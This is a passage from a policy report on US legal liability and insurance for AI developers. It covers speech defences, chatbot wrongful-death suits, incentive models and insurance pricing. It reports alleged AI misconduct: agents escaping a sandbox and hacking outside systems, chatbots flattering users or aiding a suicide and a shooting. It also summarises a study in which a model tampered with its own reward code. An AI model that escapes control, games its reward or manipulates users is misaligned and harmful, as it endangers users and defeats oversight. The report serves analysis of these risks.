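Even if the output is speech, a victim may sue over something else, such as the product's design. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph resembles both the book and the charts. Its developer also has more control over the contents than the publisher in *Winter*, which had not written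 the book.

Speech that helps someone commit a crime can lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of a contract killer's victims to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to assist criminals. A developer that trains its model to refuse criminals' requests would not concede this.

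### What courts have ruled

The best-known rulings do not support the report in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, June 2026) that courts had rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

On 19 May 2025, a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over a false answer from ChatGPT, which ended the case in that court without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers showed it was neither negligent nor malicious. OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law. The ruling rewards work on accuracy, but it also rewards disclaimers, which cost almost nothing and don't make answers more accurate.

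Two days later, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued a preliminary ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's role-playing chatbots. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case before either side gathered evidence. The court let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of young male customers. But it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared the chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything, and the court thought the output was closer to Barrett's example of a decision left to AI.

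The court treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas in the conversations. The mother complained, for instance, that the app did not verify ages, did not let users exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. The distinction between design and ideas is hard to maintain because the alleged harm came through the conversations, but the court reasoned that the design had made those conversations possible. It also allowed claims against Google to continue, on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product and knowingly assisted the company.

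Section 230 does not appear in the order. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the court took too narrow a view of speech under the First Amendment and misapplied Barrett's opinion. The think tank AEI warns that a final ruling against treating chatbot output as speech would deter companies from developing generative AI. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* notes that a federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately after losing a motion to dismiss. The parties settled in January 2026, as the court recorded in a later *Garcia v. Character Technologies* order (2026), so the case never produced a final ruling on whether chatbot output is speech.

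Section 230 did fail as a defence in *Bouck v. Meta*, a California federal case described in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). Investors sued over fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms, alleging that scammers had made them with the help of Meta's generative tools. In another preliminary ruling, the court allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud to proceed. Baran and colleagues object that the tools work the same way for honest advertisers. The objection has some force here, because the scammers supplied the fraudulent purpose. It is weaker when a chatbot invents an accusation that nobody asked for, so the reasoning in *Bouck*, although the case concerned advertising tools, should apply even more strongly to such answers if higher courts accept it.

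In *Starbuck v. Google* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware trial judge refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over 22 statements by Google's AI, including false accusations of sexual assault. Google argued about publication, damages and malice, and the opinion does not discuss Section 230. For this motion only, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory. A company can leave out a defence for tactical reasons, so its absence is weak evidence of whether it would have worked.

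The First Amendment mattered in *Starbuck* because it requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. They must prove this about the people responsible for the publication, which is difficult when a model produces a statement that no employee has read. Starbuck's case was easier because he had sent Google two written notices before the disputed statements appeared. Delaware courts also ask, at this stage, only whether success is possible. Adams even accepted that Google's AI might have been right when it reported giving false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Starbuck still has to prove all this, but a malice rule that depends on notice gives developers a reason to correct reported errors about public figures and much less reason to prevent errors before anyone reports them.

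The Ninth Circuit weakened Section 230 on 10 August 2026, when it held in a social media case that the statute is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230* (2026) argues that the statute's main benefit was to end weak cases early. A company can still win under the ruling, but it may have to pay for years of litigation first, which gives it a reason to settle.

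Other courts could soon face the question more directly. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who allege that Grok turned their photographs into abuse material. Rulings in other Grok cases have been procedural. A California judge refused to pause or transfer one case (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*), and a New York judge would not delay another case's move to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). xAI has also sued to block a Minnesota law against apps that create fake nude images, and the judge asked why the company had waited three months to sue (Techdirt, *Judge To xAI*, 2026).

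The widow of a man killed in a mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

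### Bills that would settle the question

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity for content their systems generate. Fortune reports that it stalled after Senator Ted Cruz objected. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would go further by classifying AI systems as products and letting people sue in federal court over defective designs. By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about their models.

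Congress can change Section 230, but it cannot override the First Amendment. If the courts ruled that a model's answers were fully protected speech, Hawley's bills could not revive the claims barred by that ruling. Congress could grant developers an immunity like the one Lummis proposes even if the courts rejected both defences.

### Which harms would still cost the developer money

If both defences fail, developers face ordinary tort liability for false accusations, dangerous advice and instructions that help criminals, although victims still have to prove their cases. If the defences succeed, developers will not be liable for much of that harm. Even then, claims over agents' actions would mostly survive, as would claims over a company's own promises. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October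 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety. Section 230 does not cover a company's own marketing, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But a developer can also reduce this risk by promising less, without making anyone safer. Florida is bringing similar claims, and *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned them to a state court without ruling on their merits.

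A defence that covers only some harms can still discourage a developer from buying a safeguard that would also prevent others. Suppose that, of the $100 million of expected harm a year that the $30 million safeguard in the earlier example prevents, $60 million would come from instructions the model writes for criminals and $40 million from its agents' actions. Suppose also that victims win half the time. Without either defence, the safeguard saves the developer $50 million a year in damages, so the developer buys it. If the instructions are protected speech, it saves only $20 million, so the developer does without it and the harm from agents continues too, even though no defence covers that harm.

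If courts follow *Garcia* and distinguish a product's design from the ideas in its output, developers will have a legal reason to add age checks and content controls, but less reason to make the output accurate.

The strength of a speech defence in cases of large-scale misuse depends partly on whether the output is code or advice. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York treated computer code as speech but upheld an order against a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. A hospital patient injured by AI-written malware could make a similar argument. The defence is stronger for written advice on making a pathogen, which does nothing until someone follows it. If courts applied *Rice* narrowly, the victims would have to prove that the developer intended to help. A merely careless developer would owe them nothing, so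 tort law would give it no reason to pay for better safeguards against such requests.

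## Whether lawsuits steer safety work toward product harms

When courts let victims sue over a chatbot's design, its developer has a reason to fix the features that plaintiffs complain about. Most complaints so far come from users who were harmed, or from their families. Developers might respond by hiring more staff to protect users. Or they might move staff away from work on rarer and larger dangers, such as models that could help someone make a pathogen, in which case lawsuits would make users safer but raise the risk to everyone else.

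### The main suits

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, was the first wrongful-death suit against an American chatbot company. According to the allegations summarised in K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a 14-year-old had formed an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot before his suicide. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. K&L Gates also observes that plaintiffs increasingly target a system's guardrails, default settings, crisis procedures and marketing, to frame the case as a dispute about a defective product rather than speech.

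The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They alleged that ChatGPT had become their son's suicide coach and had isolated him from his family (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They also alleged that OpenAI had cut short safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to launch it ahead of a rival. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing in its answer to the complaint that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

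In February, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated 12 California suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, over the Raine family's opposition. The families who requested coordination blamed ChatGPT's lasting memory of intimate details, its human mannerisms, its flattery and its tendency to prolong conversations, as well as poor testing and a failure to warn. In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal, a local news site, put the number of coordinated suits at 33 by December in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who are still finding out whether the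 law can hold the company responsible.

Other lawsuits allege bad medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medicine.

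Some of the victims never used the chatbot. First County Bank filed one of the 12 suits in the February order as executor for a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court on 10 May 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location and weapons. The widow says OpenAI should have built the product to alert someone when a user described a specific plan to hurt the public. OpenAI replies that the answers were factual and widely available elsewhere, and has asked the court to dismiss the case. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation.

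The states' own suits are broader. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, with penalties that could reach billions of dollars, according to Stan. On 14 October, less than two months ago, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints allege that OpenAI made misleading safety claims, collected children's data without proper consent, and made its models flatter users to keep them talking. They also raise the danger of AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, and Iowa's includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests such agents.

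### What the companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI have changed their products repeatedly since *Garcia*. The dates below come mostly from their own announcements.

| Date | Change | Litigation at the time | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis pop-ups and stricter models for minors | *Garcia* filed the same week | Press coverage of the death |
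| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Two Texas families had sued days earlier | An investigation by the Texas attorney general |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that flattered users | No wrongful-death suit against OpenAI yet | Users' complaints |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine* filed a month earlier | Press coverage; a Federal Trade Commission inquiry |
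| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress | *Raine* pending | The same inquiry; a new California law on companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Several families' suits pending | The same inquiry; a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | *Raine* and later suits pending | The California law; plans to allow adult content for adults |
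| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Several suits blame this model | Newer models; OpenAI reported that 0.1% of users chose it on a given day |
| April 2026 | OpenAI keeps an alleged stalker's account blocked | A court ordered it | OpenAI had already suspended the account |

Only the last change followed from a court order. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a woman sued because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs. But OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order's main effect on the account was to prevent OpenAI from restoring it.

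The parental controls are the change most likely to have been a response to litigation. OpenAI announced them in a post on the day the Raine family sued, and launched them five weeks later. But newspapers covered the boy's death that same day, and the company may have been reacting to the coverage more than to the prospect of damages. When Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chat for minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence that lawsuits played no part, because the company was still fighting them and had little reason to mention them. The withdrawal of the flattering update most clearly had another cause, since users noticed the problem within days and complained.

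Lawsuits and publicity also reinforce each other. A complaint gives journalists documents to quote, and coverage brings lawyers new clients. The companies can also see what happened to social media firms. Martin notes that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming children. Some of this probably affected the timing of the changes in the table. However, those changes mainly protect users, apart from the block on the alleged stalker's account.

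### How paying for one kind of safety can reduce another

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this might matter. It considers an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time preparing pupils for the test. If that time comes out of lessons that encourage curiosity, which the test doesn't measure, the pupils may end up worse off than if the teacher had received a fixed salary.

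For an AI developer, let u be its work on product harms and c its work on catastrophic risk. Each unit of u saves the company r in damages and lost customers, and each unit of c saves it s. Suppose the cost of doing both is

½u² + ½c² + kuc,

where k is between −1 and 1 and measures how the two kinds of work affect each other. If they compete for the same people, k is positive, because more of one makes the other more expensive. If they share tools, k is negative. The company does best, as long as the answer is not below zero, by choosing

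c = (s − kr) / (1 − k²).

New lawsuits over product harms raise r but don't change s. The table uses invented figures to show how work on catastrophic risk changes when r rises from 2 to 3 and s stays at 2.

| Relationship between the two kinds of work | k | Catastrophic-risk work before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| They are independent | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| They share tools | −0.5 | 4 | 4.67 |

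So the same lawsuits can halve the work on catastrophic risk, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on the sign of k. Work on product harms is most likely to compete with work on catastrophic risk in the short run, when a company can't quickly hire more people who understand its models or find more testing time before a launch.

Money is less likely to be the constraint. If each of the 33 coordinated suits ended in a $20 million award (again an invented figure), the total would be $660 million. Martin puts OpenAI's valuation in May 2026 at $852 billion, more than a thousand times as much.

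Holmström and Milgrom also showed that an employer can avoid the problem by assigning tasks that are easy to measure to some employees and tasks that are hard to measure to others. A developer could likewise have a separate team for catastrophic risk, with its own budget and computing power. That helps only while the company's leaders protect the budget, and they face the same lawsuits as everyone else in the company.

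An employer in this model can also weaken the reward for the measured task. Courts can't do this, because they must decide an injured person's case on its merits, regardless of how the decision affects a company's research plans. The better remedy is to raise s by making developers pay more for catastrophic risk.

### Where the suits fall

Trout sorts accidents by who the victims are and by how large and frequent the harm is. The upper row covers small, frequent accidents, and the lower row covers rare, sudden ones that cost more than $100 million. "Small" refers to financial cost, so an accident that kills one person belongs in the upper row. The first example in each cell is Trout's.

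| | Victims are customers | Victims are third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows faulty advice. **Suits:** *Garcia*, *Raine*, the medical-advice cases | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work. **Suits:** the Florida State shooting, the Connecticut killing, the stalking case |
| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a core platform and causes widespread shutdowns. **Suits:** none of those above | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes. **Suits:** one case against five developers |

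Trout's analysis covers accidents but not deliberate attacks, so the shooting and stalking cases fit the grid only if the developer's failure to stop the misuse counts as the accident.

Most of the suits are in the upper left. Trout expects liability to add least there, because customers avoid products they can see are dangerous. But a lonely teenager may prefer a chatbot that agrees with everything, and the parents may not know what it is saying. The market can then reward a dangerous feature, so a lawsuit over it does more good than Trout's general rule suggests.

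The suit in the lower right dates from November 2026, when four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident that July, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI did not discover it for days. According to the complaint, other agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the developers cannot control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

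This case shows that plaintiffs can bring catastrophic risk before a court, but a suit like this is a poor substitute for a claim for damages. The groups want an injunction, which is an order to stop or change something, and California's unfair competition law doesn't allow damages. It also requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property themselves, which is hard for a group worried about a disaster that hasn't happened. If the groups won, an injunction could cost the developers far more than any of the family suits. At present a developer has to weigh the small chance of an injunction against dozens of ordinary claims for deaths that have already occurred.

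### What the laboratories' work shows

Measuring whether safety work has shifted toward product harms would require figures for the staff, spending or computing power devoted to each type of harm before and after the suits. Listed American companies must disclose their total spending on research and development, but accounting rules do not require them to report how much they spent on safety or on which kind. Published research is the best substitute, although companies keep some safety work secret for good reasons.

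*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covers only research relevant to large-scale misuse or accidents. The companies had published little or nothing on systems that are safe by design, on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, or on deliberately building misaligned models to study them. The researchers did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to do this work. All 80 papers predate *Garcia*, so these gaps existed before any family had sued a chatbot company over a death.

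A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025), suggests that any diversion of effort was away from product harms. It examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, while their attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, declined. The study found significant gaps in research on healthcare, hallucinations and persuasive or addictive features, which are close to the subjects of the current suits. Its data end five months before *Raine*, so they don't cover OpenAI's reaction to the wave of suits that followed.

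Work on catastrophic risk also continued in 2025, the first full year after *Garcia*. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The growth in published safety frameworks that year is further evidence of attention to catastrophic risk, though writing a framework costs much less than carrying it out. This evidence doesn't show how much of that work companies would have done without the lawsuits.

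OpenAI's best-known retreat from long-term safety research came too early for chatbot lawsuits to have caused it. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, five months before *Garcia* was filed. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The eight states now cite the broken promise against OpenAI. Leike's complaint was about product launches, which still compete with long-term safety research for staff and computing power far more than parental controls do.

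### Safeguards that serve both purposes

Some of the changes in the table help only users. Parental controls won't stop an agent from hacking a database, and a crisis pop-up won't stop someone from designing a pathogen. Other safeguards work against both kinds of harm. A system that scans conversations for signs of planned violence can, with different training data, also scan for attempts to make weapons. The procedures for sending a suspicious conversation to a human reviewer and for stopping a banned user from opening a second account are much the same in both cases.

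Training a model not to flatter its users may help too. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic and elsewhere, trained a model in a series of environments where it could earn rewards dishonestly, starting with flattering a user's political views. They then placed it in a new environment where it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a model without the earlier training never did. Training the model to stop cheating in the early environments made it tamper with its reward less often, though it still did so sometimes. This was one experiment in artificial settings, and the effect was small, but it suggests that fixing an ordinary product fault can reduce a more dangerous behaviour.

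Longer testing before a release would also serve both purposes. If the families in *Raine* and the coordinated cases show that rushed testing was careless, other developers will have a reason to delay launches, and they can use the extra weeks to run tests for dangerous capabilities as well as tests with distressed users. That choice is up to each developer, and one that only wants to avoid similar suits will test for the harms those suits would allege.

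Lawsuits over small harms can also create legal duties that apply to large ones. The widow in the Florida State case wants developers to have a duty to report a specific plan for imminent violence. If courts recognised that duty, it would be hard to confine to shootings, and developers would also have to watch for plans to release a pathogen. The idea has a precedent in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and judges may not think a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users.

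A duty to prevent suicides would transfer less easily to other harms. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT in favour of the coordinated state proceedings. One of his reasons, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A ruling that OpenAI knew its chatbot endangered depressed teenagers would therefore do little to help the victims of a cyberattack. The third-party suits in the grid's upper right are few, but they matter for catastrophic risk because they are the ones that could establish what developers owe to strangers.

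### When research becomes evidence

A developer can also reduce its exposure by learning less about its own products. Recent suits over a mass shooting in Canada illustrate Ramakrishnan's worry that negligence law punishes companies for investigating danger. Edelson PC (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm, says OpenAI's leadership overruled a recommendation to notify the Canadian police about the future attacker's conversations. The company closed the account, and the plaintiffs allege that it did nothing when the attacker opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly the week before the suits were filed. The recommendation is among the most useful facts for the plaintiffs, and it exists only because someone at OpenAI reviewed the conversations.

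The case against the five developers relies even more on what companies have disclosed. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a Google DeepMind paper on the danger of catastrophe, and it cites Anthropic's share prospectus. Executives may become more guarded as a result, but securities law still pushes companies to disclose serious risks in a prospectus, because investors can sue a company that hides them.

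The best evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages safety work comes from computer security. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with hacked companies. Lawyers often took charge of the investigation to keep its findings out of court. Some told investigators not to write a report or recommend improvements, which left the companies less able to prevent the next attack. AI developers have the same reason to put their lawyers in charge of research on dangers and to keep quiet about near misses.

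OpenAI has not stopped all such research. In October 2025, two months after *Raine*, it published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people, and the figure could help plaintiffs. But by then OpenAI could hardly have claimed not to know about the problem. The stronger test is whether companies investigate dangers that nobody has sued over yet, but outsiders can't see which studies a company never started.

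Under the law, however, ignorance is no defence if a careful company would have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they must test their products. Concealment can be worse for a company than either knowledge or ignorance. According to court filings that became public in 2025, Meta ended a study after it suggested that people felt less depressed when they stopped using Facebook. Meta said the study's method was flawed, but the allegation still gave plaintiffs evidence that a finished study might not have. Martin reports that a New Mexico jury found Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

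Courts also try not to discourage repairs. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective or its maker careless. The rule generally protects the repair but not the study that led to it. The protection is weaker in California's state courts, where most of the families are suing OpenAI. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that California's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, so a jury considering such a claim could hear about the parental controls.

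The duty to test is also harder to enforce for catastrophic risk, because someone who sues over a new kind of AI accident would have to show what tests the developer should have run and what those tests would have found. The developer's own staff may be the only people who could have designed them. The plaintiffs in *Borel*, by contrast, could cite decades of medical research on asbestos that the manufacturers should have followed.

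## How insurers can make a firm safer, and when they fail

Liability insurance covers the damages a company owes to other people, up to a policy limit, in return for a yearly premium. Because the insurer will have to pay if an accident happens, it has a reason to ask beforehand what tests a developer should run, whereas a court considers this only afterwards. Insurance can make the company safer if the insurer rewards care or insists on it, but it can also make the company more careless, because the insurer now bears the loss.

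### How a distant loss becomes this year's cost

A developer that never expects to pay for harm has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a group advising California on AI policy, whose draft report had suggested that insurance could make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, even without liability.

A developer that courts might hold liable has a reason to seek insurance. The insurer estimates the expected loss from past claims or, where it has none, from a model of how accidents happen, then adds its own costs and a profit. According to Trout, insurers usually aim for a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 40% to 60%, so the premium is often about twice the expected loss. The developer pays this every year, even if the accident never happens, so a manager who would ignore a 2% chance of disaster still has to budget for the premium.

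The insurer can then offer a discount to developers that take a precaution, or refuse to cover those that don't. The insurer's judgement is somewhat credible because it loses money if it is wrong. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that a certifier has a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay it.

In the earlier example, a $30 million safeguard halves the 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. If an insurer covers the whole loss, can check the safeguard and adds nothing for its own costs, it would cut the yearly premium from $200 million to $100 million once the safeguard is in place. The developer would therefore buy the safeguard and be $70 million a year better off.

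Now suppose the insurer can't judge the safeguard, so it charges 2% of the developer's $10 billion annual revenue. The premium is $200 million with or without the safeguard, so buying the safeguard would add $30 million to the developer's costs and save it nothing. The premium still discourages activity. A new service that brought in $1 billion of revenue would add $20 million to the premium, and the developer would drop the service if it expected less than $20 million in profit before paying the added premium. But revenue is a rough measure of danger. A harmless service that sells well raises the premium, while a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally may not raise it.

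Setting the right discount is harder than setting a condition, because the insurer has to know how much the safeguard reduces the risk before it can offer the $100 million discount. It can insist on the safeguard knowing only that it is worth having.

### When insurance does more good than harm

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. The harm it causes depends on how the developer would have behaved without insurance.

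| Developer's position | What the safeguard saves it each year | Does it pay $30 million for the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay the full $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $2 billion to lose | $20 million | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that follows revenue | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that reflects the safeguard | $100 million | Yes |

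A developer that would have to pay for all the harm it caused would buy the safeguard even without insurance. Insurance can't make that developer safer, and a premium based on revenue makes it less safe. Insurance improves safety at the developer with only $2 billion to lose, but only if the insurer can see whether the safeguard is in place or requires it.

Trout calls this kind of improvement a "net regulatory effect", meaning that insurance reduces harm compared with what liability, customers and self-interest would achieve without it, even after allowing for moral hazard. This can happen only if something is already distorting the company's incentives and the insurer does more to correct that distortion than its cover does to encourage carelessness.

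A lack of assets is one such distortion. Trout also lists the race for market share, the hope of a government rescue, and the overconfidence of founders who have never seen a disaster in their industry. These distortions also make companies less willing to buy insurance. The developer with $2 billion to lose faces an expected loss of $40 million a year, so it would be unlikely to pay a $200 million premium voluntarily. Some proposals would therefore make insurance compulsory.

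Insurers can limit moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder, through a deductible (the amount it pays before the insurer pays anything) or a low policy limit. In the example, the developer would buy the safeguard only if its share of the loss exceeded $3 billion. A $100 million deductible, which would seem severe in most businesses, would make the safeguard worth only $1 million a year to the developer.

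Insurance might also help with the winner's curse, in which the boldest developers tend to be those that underestimate the danger. Trout argues that insurers are better at judging rare risks because they deal with so many of them. But insurers can suffer from the same problem, because when several bid for a developer's business, the lowest quote may come from the one that underestimates the risk most. Trout thinks insurers' general dislike of uncertain risks protects them, but also notes that those entering a new market may charge too little to win customers and collect data.

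### Which risks, customers and insurers work best

Inspections are expensive, so an insurer that sells thousands of small policies gives each customer a standard form, while one that may have to pay a huge claim has a reason to send engineers. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. When a new risk is small, insurers often sell limited cover, wait for claims and adjust their prices. They can't learn about a catastrophe this way, so they have to work out in advance how it might happen.

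Insurers handle catastrophic risks reasonably well when they know they are covering them. Life insurers model pandemics and came through COVID-19 without much trouble. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not recognised that a pandemic could affect them and lost heavily. For AI, this suggests that a policy that names catastrophic risks will do more for safety than one that covers them by accident.

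Some risks make it hard for a premium to influence behaviour. Workers exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when a higher premium could no longer change what their employers had done and some of the companies no longer existed. Criminals may also prefer insured victims, because kidnappers and hackers who lock a company's files can expect a larger ransom when an insurer will pay. When technology changes fast, past claims are a poor guide to future ones.

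A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm, by helping its customers avoid blame. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites research on employment insurance which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding discrimination lawsuits rather than on running a fair workplace. Strict liability makes such coaching less useful, because a company can't escape liability by hiding evidence of carelessness. Trout gives workers' compensation as a success. After American states made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also changed a great deal over that period, so it is hard to know how much insurers contributed to the fall.

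The insurers best at making firms safer tend to specialise in one industry. Scholars on both sides of the debate agree that these specialists can reduce losses, as the nuclear industry's insurers have. Many are mutuals, owned by their policyholders, who therefore have a reason to watch one another. A captive insurer, owned by the one company it insures, is a much weaker check because that company can overrule it.

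An insurer that pays for safety research may lose the customer it made safer to a rival with a lower price, so a monopoly has more reason to fund the research. Trout cites Swiss housing insurance as an example. But if courts judge negligence by the standards of the industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry also has an incentive to keep those standards from rising, because that keeps claims down.

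Frontier AI developers meet some of these conditions. There are few of them, they would need large policies, and they have the staff to answer an insurer's questions. But their technology changes quickly, and some of the worst dangers involve criminals. Small businesses that deploy AI would probably get the standard-form policy.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

The clearest evidence that pricing matters comes from American petrol stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to cover the costs. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank each year, no matter how old the tank was or whether it had leaked before, and fuel taxes paid for the rest.

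By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the two states' outcomes. Private insurers charged according to risk, and one large insurer's base rates in 2004 ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

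| State | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|
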